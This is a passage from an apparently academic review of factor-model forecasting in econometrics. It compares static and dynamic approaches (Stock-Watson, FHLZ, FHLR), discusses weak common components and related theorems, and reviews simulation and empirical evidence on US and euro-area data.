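The shares are probably too high. The method cannot produce a negative share, so errors in the spectral estimate would give positive shares even in a panel without a weak common component, and no standard errors are reported. The shares also depend on the choice of eight static factors, because the method counts any pervasive factor beyond the eighth as weak. When Gersing and colleagues used twelve factors, the share exceeded 5 per cent in 68 series instead of 94. The remaining weak movement may be genuine, or may reflect estimation error or other omitted factors.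 They also treated several months of the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic as outliers and replaced them with interpolated values, so the shares mostly describe calmer periods.

In a study of monetary policy using data from 1979 to 2011, Gersing and colleagues estimated how industrial production, unemployment, prices and the one-year interest rate respond to an unexpected rise in that rate. When they used only the static common components of these four variables, prices appeared to rise after the tightening, which economists regard as a sign of a misspecified model. Adding four principal components removed this anomaly, but the estimated effect on prices then grew without limit and the long-run effect on industrial production was positive. The results were more plausible with the dynamic common components of the same four variables. Industrial production and prices settled at lower levels,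 and unemployment returned to its starting point. The differences were statistically significant, though only by the lenient standard of 68 per cent confidence bands. These results suggest that the weak common component contains real information, but they do not establish that it improves forecasts.

### Different uses of the term "weak factor"

In most of the literature, a weak factor is something other than a part of the weak common component. Barigozzi and Hallin distinguish these meanings:

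| Meaning | What happens to the factor's eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly diverging ("rate-weak") factor | Grows without bound, but more slowly than the number of series | A shock to large firms, whose share of all firms shrinks as the panel grows |
| Block-specific factor | Grows with the size of the blocks it affects | A shock that affects all French series but no German ones |
| Factor in the weak common component | Stays bounded in the covariance matrix | Last month's common factor, which only a few series load |

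A rate-weak factor is still pervasive, so it belongs to the static common component. A block-specific factor can be strong or weak across the whole panel, depending on what share of the series its blocks contain. The weak common component usually consists of past values of factors that may be very strong. Gersing and colleagues mean only this last kind when they write that weak factors are everywhere.

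### Does the order of the series rule out slow growth?

Barigozzi and Hallin argue that rate-weak factors do not exist unless the panel has a block structure. Their starting point is that the order of the series is arbitrary. They illustrate this with a panel of 240 series and one factor. A third of the series have a loading of 0.25, a third have a loading of 1 and a third have a loading of about 1.39. All have uncorrelated noise with variance one. The largest eigenvalue is then one plus the sum of the squared loadings, but how it grows depends on the order in which the series enter the panel:

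| Series included | Smallest loadings first | Largest loadings first | Large and small alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 156 | 81 |
| 160 | 86 | 236 | 161 |
| 240 | 241 | 241 | 241 |

All three columns describe the same panel, but only the alternating order gives growth in proportion to the number of series. Someone extrapolating from the second column would conclude that the factor is exceptionally strong, while extrapolating from the third would suggest that it is rate-weak.

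To turn this into a theorem, Barigozzi and Hallin assume that the series are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. They treat the panel's covariance matrix as the result of a random draw and consider how much its largest eigenvalue rises when one more series is added. They argue that exchangeability makes the expected increase the same for every added series. The eigenvalue therefore stays bounded if that increase is zero, and its expected value grows in proportion to $n$ if the increase is positive, which rules out growth at a rate such as $\sqrt n$.

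The step about equal expected increases is wrong. Take uncorrelated series whose variances are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 1 and 2. These series are exchangeable, and the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is the largest of the $n$ variances. Its expected value is

$$E\left[\lambda_1^{(n)}\right] = 1 + \frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 1.5 for one series, 1.67 for two and 1.75 for three. The expected increase from the $n$-th series is $1/(n(n+1))$, so it shrinks as the panel grows. It is always positive, which by Barigozzi and Hallin's reasoning would make the eigenvalue grow without bound, yet it never exceeds 2. Exchangeability means that any series could have come last. It does not mean that the last series adds as much to a panel of a thousand as to a panel of two.

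The law of large numbers supports most of their conclusion without this step. If an unlimited supply of series is exchangeable, we can treat the loadings on a factor as independent draws from one distribution. Loadings of standardised series on a factor with variance one cannot exceed one in absolute value, so their squares have a finite mean $m$, and

$$\frac{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \dots + b_n^2}{n} \to m.$$

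If $m$ is positive, the sum of squared loadings and the factor's eigenvalue both grow in proportion to $n$. If $m$ is zero, no series loads on the factor. A factor therefore cannot affect only a share of the series that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

But the same reasoning rules out the weak common component. If the responses to past shocks are also draws from one distribution, then any pattern of delay in the panel, or one arbitrarily close to it, occurs in a positive share of the series. Averages over the series in one month can then recover it. An infinitely large panel could not contain only five slow series, just as it could not contain a factor that affects only $\sqrt n$ series. Barigozzi and Hallin nevertheless maintain that rate-weak factors do not occur and that weak common components are everywhere. Under full exchangeability, a static model could miss common movement only by using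 too few factors.

The roughly linear growth of all eight eigenvalues in their FRED-MD exercise cannot settle the question either, because adding series in random order tends to produce such growth whatever the nature of the factors. Suppose a factor affects only 11 of the 126 series, about the square root of 126. On average, a random half of the panel contains five or six of those 11, and the sum of the factor's squared loadings grows linearly as series are added. Whether that growth would continue in a larger panel depends on series that are not in the data set.

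### The case for slowly growing factors

Freyaldenhoven (2021), in *Factor Models with Local Factors*, rejects the premise that new series resemble the old ones. For instance, a law may affect only large firms, and their number may grow more slowly than the panel as more firms are added. Freyaldenhoven calls a factor local if it affects about $n^\alpha$ of the $n$ series, with $\alpha$ below one, and proves that its eigenvalue grows at the same rate.

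Such factors can matter economically. In an economy of $n$ firms, a shock to one sector noticeably affects aggregate growth if the sector contains proportionally more than $\sqrt n$ firms. Freyaldenhoven derives the same threshold for the factors that determine expected returns on financial assets.

Local factors would also explain why the eigenvalues of real panels rarely fall into a large group and a small one. Freyaldenhoven found that the eigenvalues of a panel of 94 US macroeconomic series decline gradually, with no clear gap. In another paper, Freyaldenhoven developed a test for loadings concentrated on a few series and found strong evidence of local factors in two economic applications. This is evidence against factors that affect every series, but it is compatible with exchangeability, since a factor could affect a small share of the series that stays constant as the panel grows.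 Barigozzi and Hallin similarly argue that one cannot tell from the data how a block's share of the series would change in a larger panel, so they prefer to keep that share at its actual value instead of letting it shrink to zero.

According to Barigozzi and Hallin, Onatski uses slow growth as an approximation for panels in which the smallest factor eigenvalues are hard to distinguish from the idiosyncratic ones. This justification does not depend on what a larger panel would look like. Barigozzi and Hallin reply that factors this hard to detect involve only small correlations between series, so missing them does little harm as long as the forecaster also predicts the idiosyncratic components.

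In a 2023 article, Bai and Ng allow the sum of squared loadings to grow as slowly as $n^\alpha$ for any $0 < \alpha \le 1$, a condition that *Linear Regression with Common Unobserved Heterogeneity* restates. Gersing and colleagues cite this work to support the view that principal components can recover any factor whose eigenvalue diverges, while Barigozzi and Hallin put the threshold at growth of order $\sqrt n$. The two groups also describe FRED-MD differently, even though Barigozzi belongs to both. Gersing and colleagues use Freyaldenhoven's method and classify only six of the eight static factors as having eigenvalues that grow at a rate of $\sqrt n$ or faster, and the other two as having eigenvalues that grow more slowly.

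The growth rate matters less for forecasting from a given panel than this dispute suggests. Five slow series among 100 produce the same eigenvalue of 3.75 whether the next 100 series would include five more or none. It matters more whether the five series' shared movement is a delayed response to a common shock, because only then can earlier data on the other 95 series help predict it.

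## When theory predicts that the dynamic model forecasts better

The weak common component can improve a forecast only if the forecaster would not otherwise use it. Barigozzi and Hallin prove a result about this (Proposition 2) for forecasters who split a series into its common and idiosyncratic parts, forecast each separately and add the results. These forecasters predict the common part from the present and past common components of all series, and the idiosyncratic part only from its own past.

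According to the proposition, when a panel has finitely many static factors and common shocks, summing the two linear forecasts gives the best linear forecast possible from the same information if the dynamic components are used, but generally not if the static components are used. The dynamic sum is also more accurate than the best linear forecast from any combination of the static components.

### Why the dynamic forecasts add up and the static ones need not

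When two groups of predictors are uncorrelated, a joint regression on both gives the same coefficients as a separate regression on each. In the dynamic model, the two groups are the history of the common components and the history of the series' own idiosyncratic component. They are uncorrelated at all leads and lags, so neither history helps predict the other part of the series, and a forecaster can predict the two parts separately without losing accuracy.

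In the static split, this month's factor can be correlated with next month's idiosyncratic component, which includes the weak part. Forecasting the factor and the idiosyncratic component separately ignores this correlation.

The last claim holds because a forecaster who knows the dynamic common components of all series also knows their static and weak parts. With only the static components, the forecaster observes weak movement in the target series alone, mixed with idiosyncratic noise. More information cannot make the best linear forecast worse, but it may leave it unchanged, so "outperforms" in the proposition has to include ties.

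### The slow series, one month ahead

In the worked example, a slow series is $f_t + f_{t-1}$ plus unpredictable noise with variance one, and the factor has a correlation of 0.5 with its previous value. The static common component is $1.5f_t$, and its forecast for next month is $0.75f_t$. The weak part, $f_{t-1} - 0.5f_t$, is uncorrelated with its own past, so the forecast of the static idiosyncratic component is zero and the two forecasts sum to $0.75f_t$.

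The dynamic common component next month is $f_{t+1} + f_t$, and its forecast is $0.5f_t + f_t = 1.5f_t$, twice the forecast of the static common component. The difference is the predictable part of next month's weak component. This part depends on this month's factor, not on the weak component's own past.

| Forecast of a slow series | Formula | Mean squared error | Relative to own past only |
|---|---|---|---|
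| Best forecast from the series' own past | long autoregression | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| Sum of the two static forecasts | $0.75f_t$ | 2.3125 | 0.85 |
| Sum of the two dynamic forecasts | $1.5f_t$ | 1.75 | 0.64 |
| SW's regression on this month's factor | $1.5f_t$ | 1.75 | 0.64 |

The dynamic forecast's error consists of next month's shock, which has variance 0.75, and the noise. The static sum's error variance is larger by $0.75^2 = 0.5625$ because the sum uses only half of the factor's effect. SW also uses a static factor, but it avoids this loss by regressing next month's value of the whole series on that factor. The estimated coefficient therefore captures the factor's full effect on the series, including its effect through the weak part.

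The static sum loses less when the factor is more persistent, because this month's factor is then a closer substitute for last month's:

| Correlation of the factor with its previous value | Error of the dynamic sum | Error of the static sum | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1% |

The horizon matters even more. In forecasts of the value six months ahead, the excess is below 0.4 per cent however persistent the factor is, because a one-month delay hardly affects what the series will do half a year later. The dynamic model can therefore gain much at long horizons only if the delays are long.

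Barigozzi and Hallin also word their result too strongly. They write that the squared error of the dynamic forecast is almost surely no larger than that of the static one, which would mean that the dynamic forecast is at least as accurate every month. Their proof shows this only for the expected squared error, so the advantage appears only in an average over many forecasts. Suppose the factor is 1 this month, so the dynamic forecast is 1.5 and the static sum is 0.75. If noise brings the series to 0.5, the dynamic forecast misses by 1 and the static sum by only 0.25. If the data are normally distributed, the static sum is closer to the outcome in 41 per cent of months.

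### When a regression on lagged factors matches the dynamic forecast

SW's regression comes close to implementing the best combined forecast from the static components, which Barigozzi and Hallin call "hardly implementable". The static idiosyncratic component is the series minus a weighted sum of the current factors, so its history can be computed from the histories of the series and the factors. With enough lags of both, SW's regression gives the best combined forecast.

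A more general equivalence follows from the same definitions, although Barigozzi and Hallin do not state it. Suppose that the common shocks can be recovered from the present and past static factors.

1. The shocks up to month $t$ determine the dynamic common component of every series up to month $t$.
2. Subtracting the target's dynamic common component from its own past values gives its dynamic idiosyncratic component.
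3. The factors' history and the target's own history therefore contain everything the dynamic forecast uses, and by Proposition 2 they contain nothing that would improve on it.

Under this condition, a regression on enough factor lags and own lags gives exactly the dynamic forecast. Barigozzi and Hallin use the weak common component to explain why dynamic forecasts have beaten static ones even when the static model's assumptions hold. This explains a win over a method that adds two static forecasts, but it explains a win over SW only if SW's regression omits necessary lags.

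The condition usually holds, according to Gersing (2026), in *A Distributed Lag Approach to the Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*. Gersing assumes that the factors follow an autoregressive moving-average process driven by the common shocks. If there are more static factors than shocks, their present and past values reveal the shocks for almost all parameter values. For example, let one shock drive two factors:

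$$F_{1t} = u_t - 3u_{t-1}, \qquad F_{2t} = u_t - 2u_{t-1}.$$

The history of either factor alone is not enough to recover the shock, but the current values of both are, since $3F_{2t} - 2F_{1t} = u_t$. Gersing cites several studies that found more static factors than shocks in real panels. The FRED-MD estimates reported earlier, eight factors and four shocks, fit this pattern.

With equal numbers of factors and shocks, the filter from shocks to factors must have an inverse that uses only present and past values. Econometricians call such a filter minimum phase. The single factor $F_t = u_t - 0.5u_{t-1}$ qualifies, because

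$$u_t = F_t + 0.5F_{t-1} + 0.25F_{t-2} + \dots$$

The number of weak factors does not determine whether the dynamic model forecasts better. Gersing and colleagues construct a panel in which every series responds to this month's shock, and the responses to earlier shocks fade at a different rate in each series. These lagged responses are too small in most series to be pervasive, so the panel has one static factor and infinitely many weak ones. Because the static factor is the shock itself, its lags are enough to reconstruct all the movement from the weak factors.

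### The cost of the lags

In the worked example, SW needed no lags. If the slow series instead responded two months late, with common component $f_t + f_{t-2}$, a regression on this month's factor alone would have an error variance of 2.5. Adding last month's factor would reduce it to 1.75, the same as for the dynamic forecast. With one factor, this adds only one coefficient to the regression.

With eight factors, each further month of lags costs eight. In a one-month-ahead regression, each estimated coefficient raises the expected squared error by roughly one part in the number of observations. With 119 observations, eight coefficients add about 7 per cent, so the lag has to remove more than that to be worth including. Most series in a panel would gain much less from it than the slow series do. (In the three-way comparison on US data discussed later, extra lags made SW's forecasts worse.)

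The number of lags needed depends on the factor. Forecasting the factor $u_t - 0.5u_{t-1}$ itself from the last two months of data gives an error only about 1 per cent above the minimum. For $u_t - u_{t-1}$, which can arise when a forecaster differences data that were already stationary, the error approaches the minimum much more slowly. Using the last $p$ months gives an error of $1 + 1/(p+1)$ times the minimum, which is 14 per cent above it with six months of data and 8 per cent above it with twelve.

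Gersing's distributed-lag estimator puts the equivalence to use. It starts with ordinary principal components as estimates of the static factors and then regresses each series on their current and lagged values:

$$x_{it} = \beta_{i0}F_t + \beta_{i1}F_{t-1} + \dots + \beta_{ip}F_{t-p} + \xi_{it}.$$

The fitted value is the dynamic common component, and subtracting the static common component from it gives the weak common component. This method doesn't require estimating a spectral density matrix, choosing a bandwidth or counting the common shocks. Gersing points out that the equation resembles Stock and Watson's regressions. The equation explains a series in the same month, but putting $x_{i,t+h}$ on the left and adding the target's own past to the right turns it into SW with factor lags.

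Gersing's estimates converge at the rate of the larger of $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt T$. For 115 series and 120 months, both terms are about 0.09, compared with a bound of 0.21 for FHLZ. These bounds are not forecast errors, but they suggest why Gersing's simpler estimator may do better in short samples. Unlike FHLZ, it assumes a finite number of static factors and a finite number of lags.

In simulated panels with ten slow series, the distributed-lag estimates of a slow series' common component were more accurate than those from dynamic principal components. Gersing also checked nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals for the weak component. With uncorrelated noise, they contained the true value 72 per cent of the time with 30 series and 60 months, 86 per cent with 60 series and 120 months, and 95 per cent with 120 series and 240 months. So even when the model is correct, the standard errors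 understate the uncertainty about the weak component with ten years of monthly data.

Euro-area data show how often lags are worth their cost. Gersing chose the number of lags for each series with an information criterion designed for estimated factors:

| Panel | Series × periods | Series with at least one lag | Static share of variance | Weak share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, monthly | 381 × 309 | 130 | 19.6% | 3.6% |
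| Euro area, quarterly | 595 × 103 | not reported | 38.9% | 0.3% |
| Germany, quarterly | 63 × 103 | 1 | not reported | not reported |

In the monthly panel, the criterion selected lags for about a third of the series, and the weak component accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in 55 of them. For the euro-area economic sentiment indicator, the share was 25.5 per cent. In the quarterly panels, the weak component was almost absent except for the investment share of German companies, where it explained 40 per cent of the variance and the static component explained 30 per cent.

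Quarterly data may average out delays of a month or two, and 103 quarters may also be too few for the criterion to select lags that do exist. The figures measure fit within the sample, so they indicate where lagged factors might improve a forecast but don't show that they do.

### Panels in which the static factors hide the shocks

The equivalence breaks down if the static factors do not reveal the shocks. Gersing's example has a single static factor,

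$$F_t = u_t - 3u_{t-1},$$

which every series loads except one. The common component of that one series is the shock $u_t$ itself. A shock now affects most of the panel three times as strongly next month as this month. The factor has variance 10, and the best forecast from its own past has an error variance of 9. Someone who knew $u_t$ could forecast it with an error variance of 1.

This looks like a large victory for the dynamic model, and Gersing recommends a spectral method for such a panel. That method does recover the shocks of past months, because

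$$u_t = -\tfrac{1}{3}F_{t+1} - \tfrac{1}{9}F_{t+2} - \dots,$$

but a forecaster in month $t$ does not have those future values. The only current evidence on $u_t$ apart from the factors is the one exceptional series. If its noise has variance one, the best use of the entire panel gives an error variance of 5. That is much better than 9, but the forecaster could get the improvement by adding this series to SW's regression.

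Gersing considers the case highly special because nearly all the series share the same response. If half of them loaded on $u_t - 2u_{t-1}$ instead, there would be two static factors, and together they would determine the shock.

A gap also remains when the number of static factors, $r$, is smaller than the number of shocks, $q$. The factors bring at most $r$ new pieces of information each month, which is too few to reveal $q$ separate shocks.

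Infinitely many static factors cause less trouble than one might expect. Proposition 2 does not cover this case, but lags can again make up for missing factors. Take the panel in which one shock fades at a different rate in every series, with rates spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, and suppose that the initial responses are positive on average and unrelated to the rates. In a very large panel, the plain average of the series is, apart from its scale,

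$$A_t = u_t + 0.213u_{t-2} + 0.082u_{t-4} + \dots,$$

and inverting this filter gives

$$u_t = A_t - 0.213A_{t-2} - 0.036A_{t-4} - \dots$$

About six months of a single average are therefore nearly enough to recover the shock. The static approach has trouble when the common components fade so slowly that it needs many lags, or when the forecaster uses only current factors.

### A perfect forecast that noise spoils

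The opposite extreme is the earlier panel in which a shock reaches series $i$ after $i-1$ months. SW has no static factors to extract from it, while the dynamic model seems to forecast the common component of every series after the first without error.

This requires knowing the common components, but a forecaster observes them only with noise. The newest shock, $u_t$, has so far affected only the first series. It will appear in the second series next month and in the third the month after, so averaging out the noise requires future data.

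Older shocks have already passed through more series. To forecast series $i$ next month, one needs the shock that the $i-1$ series ahead of it have already shown. If shocks and noise both have variance one, averaging those $i-1$ readings gives a forecast error variance of

$$1 + \frac{1}{i}.$$

| Series | With known common components | With noisy data | With static factors and own past |
|---|---|---|---|
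| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 2 |

For series far down the line, the advantage of using delays is therefore almost as large as the theory predicts, but FHLZ would not capture it. Its block autoregressions remove past shocks and leave each block with a different month's shock, so the filtered data have no common factor for principal components to extract. A method would need to follow each shock from series to series to exploit the delays.

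Leading indicators are a more realistic version of this problem. Suppose a fixed set of five series responds to a shock at once and all the others respond a month later. The only pervasive static factor is then last month's shock, which does not help forecast the late series. With the same variances as before, using the average of the five early series reduces the error from 2 to 1.17. A forecaster who knows which series lead can put them directly into a regression without a dynamic model.

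### What FHLZ has to assume

Proposition 2 assumes that the dynamic common components up to month $t$ are known. An actual forecast also requires a separate assumption, that these components can be recovered from the data observed up to month $t$. The static components don't need this assumption, because in a large panel they can be recovered from averages over the series in month $t$.

*On the Existence of One-Sided Representations for the Generalised Dynamic Factor Model* (Gersing, 2024) extends the one-sided representations behind FHLZ, from *Dynamic factor models with infinite-dimensional factor spaces* (Forni, Hallin and colleagues, 2015), to more general filters. The extension requires that the common components not be predictable indefinitely far ahead. It also requires that the series can be arranged into infinitely many blocks, so that the current shocks can be recovered from the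 present and past common components of any one block.

As in FHLZ, the proof inverts each block's filters and averages the results over many blocks. The filters must stay at least a fixed distance from zero so that their inverses don't amplify the noise without limit.

As printed, Gersing's second condition contains only this last requirement, that the smallest singular value of each block's filters (a measure of their size) must exceed a fixed positive number at almost every frequency. A pure delay satisfies it, because delaying a shock does not change its size, yet the delayed-shock panel does not reveal its newest shock. The argument also requires every block to be minimum phase, a condition given in the accompanying text. This excludes delays, because the inverse of a delay uses future values.

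Gersing considers the assumption very mild and suggests that a forecaster could ignore the few series that violate it. In the panel with the factor $u_t - 3u_{t-1}$, ignoring the exceptional series restores the assumption, but for a differently defined shock, and the forecast error variance rises from 5 back to 9. In the delayed-shock panel, if the forecaster ignores the first series, the second violates the assumption instead.

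FHLZ filters each block over time and then averages over blocks. The result is the same if one first averages over the series within each month, using the filter weights for that month's lag, and then sums over months. An average over very many series within one month contains only that month's static factors. So if $r$ is finite and the filter weights fade at a similar speed in all blocks, any shock that FHLZ recovers is a combination of present and past static factors, and SW's regression could also recover it with enough lags.

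Under these conditions, FHLZ has no more information than SW, so it can forecast better only by estimating the forecast more accurately. It may do so because it needs fewer coefficients. For example, SW with eight static factors and three months of each has 24 factor coefficients for every target, while FHLZ with three common shocks, blocks of four series and one lag has four autoregressive coefficients and three loadings per series. But FHLZ also needs an accurate spectral density matrix, which a short sample may not provide.

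### Why forecasters should keep the idiosyncratic part

Macroeconomic forecasters often predict only the common component and ignore the idiosyncratic one. Barigozzi and Hallin warn that this can reduce accuracy, especially in panels of stock volatilities. Suppose the idiosyncratic component makes up three quarters of a series' variance and has a correlation of 0.8 with its previous value, while the common component is unpredictable. Without the idiosyncratic forecast, the one-month mean squared error equals the series' variance. Including it reduces the error to 52% of that variance. A dynamic model without idiosyncratic forecasts could easily lose to a simple autoregression in such a panel, but this would not be evidence against the dynamic split.

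Barigozzi and Hallin describe factor models as a "divide and conquer" procedure, which splits each series into a common part and a remainder. The common part requires methods that exploit correlation across the whole panel. For the remainder, it is usually enough to fit a separate autoregression to each series or a sparse vector autoregression, which keeps only a few links between series.

Keeping the idiosyncratic part also limits the damage from undetected factors, which Barigozzi and Hallin then consider basically harmless.

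This is true of a factor that affects many series slightly, but not of one that affects a few series strongly. With 100 series, 100 months and uncorrelated noise of variance one, principal components cannot separate a factor from the noise if its squared loadings sum to less than about one. Those loadings can be spread over the whole panel or concentrated on five series. If the factor has a correlation of 0.8 with its previous value, the one-month errors for the affected series are:

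| Where the undetected factor acts | Factor known | Undetected, own past used | Undetected, own past dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 series | 1.004 | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| Five series | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

When the factor affects all the series, missing it raises the error by only 0.6 per cent. For the five series in the second row, the increase is 8 per cent even when the forecasts use each series' own past. A sparse model that links the five would help in forecasting any one of them.

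If the forecaster misses a common shock, the dynamic method can still forecast the common and idiosyncratic parts separately and add the results. Common shocks are uncorrelated with each other at all leads and lags, so the missed shock's contribution, which is left in the idiosyncratic part, is uncorrelated with the detected common part. Missing a static factor can do more damage, because that factor may be last month's value of one already in the model. Separate static forecasts would then ignore the link between the two factors, while SW's regression could capture it by including a lag of the detected factor.

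### Which assumptions favour which model

In the table, "dynamic" means a one-sided method such as FHLZ, with its idiosyncratic forecasts included, and "tie" means equal accuracy when all coefficients are known.

| Assumption | Consequence for the forecast | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| No series is correlated with its own or any other series' past | The two splits coincide and nothing is predictable | Tie |
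| Some series respond late, and the static forecaster adds two separate forecasts | The static sum omits part of the common shocks' effect | Dynamic |
| The static factors reveal the shocks, and SW includes enough lags | Both methods use the same information | Tie |
| The same, but only a few short lags matter | SW needs few coefficients and no spectral estimate | Static in short samples |
| The same, but long lags of many factors matter | SW has to estimate many coefficients | Dynamic, if the sample is long enough for the spectral estimate |
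| Infinitely many static factors, with shocks that fade quickly | A few factors or lags capture almost everything | Near tie, static in short samples |
| Infinitely many static factors, with shocks that fade slowly | SW needs many factors or lags | Dynamic, if the sample is long enough |
| Only a few series show the newest shock | Averaging cannot recover the shock in time | Neither; the early series should enter the regression directly |
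| Delays are short compared with the forecast horizon | The late responses are over before the target date | Tie |
| The idiosyncratic component is large and persistent | Its own past provides most of the predictive power | Whichever method keeps it |

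## Simulations and the first comparisons on macroeconomic data

In theory, FHLZ and SW often use the same information, so which of them forecasts better depends largely on estimation error. Simulations can measure this error because the researcher knows the process that generated the data. In their 2017 article on FHLZ, Forni and colleagues compared the two methods' one-month-ahead forecasts on simulated panels, some with infinitely many static factors and others for which the static model is correct.

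### Panels with infinitely many static factors

In these panels, two common shocks fade at a different rate in each series, with rates spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. The idiosyncratic components are white noise with variance one, uncorrelated across series. Forni and colleagues generated 500 panels of each size. They chose the number of shocks for FHLZ with Hallin and Liška's method and the number of factors for SW with Bai and Ng's criterion.

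They scored each forecast against the ideal one, $x^P_{i,T+1}$, which a forecaster who knew all past shocks and every series' responses would make:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i\left(\hat x_{i,T+1} - x^P_{i,T+1}\right)^2}{\sum_i\left(x^P_{i,T+1}\right)^2}.$$

The ideal forecast scores zero, and forecasting the mean for every series scores one.

| Series | Method | 60 months | 120 months | 240 months | 480 months |
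|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | FHLZ | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 30 | SW | 1.90 | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 120 | FHLZ | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 120 | SW | 1.32 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 240 | FHLZ | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 240 | SW | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

FHLZ's error was between 8 and 49 per cent smaller than SW's in all 16 panel sizes, including the four with 60 series. With 60 months of data, SW did worse than forecasting the mean. The SW figures come from regressions on the factors alone. Adding the target's own current value raised SW's error, from 0.89 to 1.16 with 120 series and 120 months, because the idiosyncratic components in these panels are unpredictable.

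The advantage is much smaller when measured by ordinary forecast errors. The average series has a variance of about 1.92, and the ideal forecast removes only 0.25 of it, or 13 per cent. The rest comes from next month's shocks and noise. Reducing the error score from 0.89 to 0.58 therefore lowers the MSFE by about 4 per cent.

Some of SW's disadvantage may come from leaving lags of the factors out of its regression. In the smallest panels, Bai and Ng's criterion selected about two factors. In a very large panel of this kind, the best two factors capture 77 per cent of the common variance, and adding the previous month's value of each would raise this to about 95 per cent. But missing lags cannot explain the whole gap, because in the largest panels the criterion selected four factors, which can capture 96 per cent, and SW's error was still 1.7 times that of FHLZ.

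FHLZ's remaining advantage appears to lie in estimating how each series responds to the shocks. Forni and colleagues also estimated the shocks and responses with a static method from 2009, which fits a vector autoregression to the principal components. With 240 series and 480 months, both methods recovered the shocks with an error of 0.08, even though the static model was wrong. For the responses, the static method's error was 0.27, against 0.10 for FHLZ.

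### Panels for which the static model is correct

For the static design, Forni and colleagues used 120 series and 240 months. The factors follow a vector autoregression with one lag, $F_t = DF_{t-1} + Ku_t$, so the ideal forecast needs only this month's factors. SW's regression therefore has the right form, provided it includes the right number of factors. The last column of the table gives the number of lags that FHLZ's block autoregressions need. This number is $r - q$, by the same count of equations and unknowns as before.

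| Common shocks, $q$ | Static factors, $r$ | FHLZ error | SW error | Lags needed by FHLZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 6 |

FHLZ had the smaller error in six of the nine cases. This experiment is the basis for the claim that the dynamic model does better even when the static model is true. Forni and colleagues repeated the claim in their 2018 article, where they wrote that the dynamic method "performs slightly better" on such data.

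They also suggested there that the dynamic method could outperform the static one when $r$ is large. In the table, however, FHLZ does worse relative to SW as the number of static factors rises, for any given number of shocks. This is probably because its small blocks then need autoregressions that are too long to estimate well from 240 months of data.

SW was also at a disadvantage because Bai and Ng's criterion chose too few factors on average in every case. When Forni and colleagues gave the 2009 static method the correct number, it estimated the series' responses more accurately than FHLZ in five cases, equally well in two and less accurately in two. FHLZ still estimated the shocks more accurately in eight of the nine cases. Forni and colleagues did not repeat SW's forecasts with the correct number of factors, so the experiment does not show how much of SW's disadvantage came from the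 static method and how much from the criterion.

Every common component in this design is a combination of current, pervasive factors, so the weak common component is zero. It therefore cannot explain FHLZ's advantage here, although Barigozzi and Hallin use it to explain why the dynamic approach wins under static assumptions. The advantage must come from estimation, including the choice of the number of factors.

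### What the simulations leave out

The static design excludes panels with as many static factors as shocks. In such a panel, one common component in each of FHLZ's blocks is an exact combination of the others, so the block autoregression has no unique solution. The exclusion covers the simplest static model, in which one white-noise shock reaches every series in the same month.

Both designs also have idiosyncratic components that are uncorrelated over time and across series. In real panels, the target's own past often improves SW forecasts, and FHLZ must also forecast the idiosyncratic components. Correlation in these components also makes it harder to determine the number of factors and shocks. Both designs keep the coefficients constant, consider only one-month-ahead forecasts, and leave out FHLR.

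Boivin and Ng (2005) argue in *Understanding and Comparing Factor-Based Forecasts* that these omissions matter. They simulated five combinations of factor estimates and forecasting equations. When the data were simple and the forecaster knew their dynamic structure, the five performed similarly. When the structure was unknown and the dynamics and errors were more realistic, one method had smaller forecast errors than the rest. It forecasts the series directly instead of splitting it in two, and it leaves the dynamics of the factors unspecified, as SW does. Boivin and Ng attribute its success to having fewer restrictions and fewer auxiliary parameters, which makes it less vulnerable to misspecification.

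### SW against FHLR on US data

The first comparisons on real data used FHLR as the dynamic method. They compared two ways of weighting the series in the factors and two ways of turning the factors into a forecast. They did not test the general dynamic model, because FHLR still assumes finitely many static factors.

Boivin and Ng forecast eight US variables from 147 monthly series covering 1959 to 1998 and found that SW generally outperformed FHLR. This agrees with their simulations, but comparing two complete methods does not show which difference between them caused the result.

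D'Agostino and Giannone, in *Comparing alternative predictors based on large-panel factor models*, dealt with this problem by nesting the methods so they could change one ingredient at a time. Weighting the series by their common share, as FHLR do, did not make forecasts significantly more accurate on a large US panel. This fits the earlier example of a panel of 100 series.

The two methods also differ in their forecasting equations. SW estimates the coefficients by unrestricted regression, while FHLR derives them from the estimated autocovariances of the common and idiosyncratic components. Boivin and Ng had concluded that such restrictions reduce accuracy, but D'Agostino and Giannone reached the opposite conclusion.

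In the published version, D'Agostino and Giannone (2012) conclude that the two methods perform similarly and produce highly collinear forecasts. When forecasts are this similar, their ranking can depend on small differences in a few months. Combining them also brings little gain. If the errors of two forecasts have equal variances and a correlation of 0.95, averaging the forecasts lowers the MSFE by only 2.5 per cent.

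The methods performed similarly over the full sample but differed in some periods. FHLR was more accurate during the Great Moderation, the calm period in the US economy from the mid-1980s until the financial crisis.

### German and Dutch output

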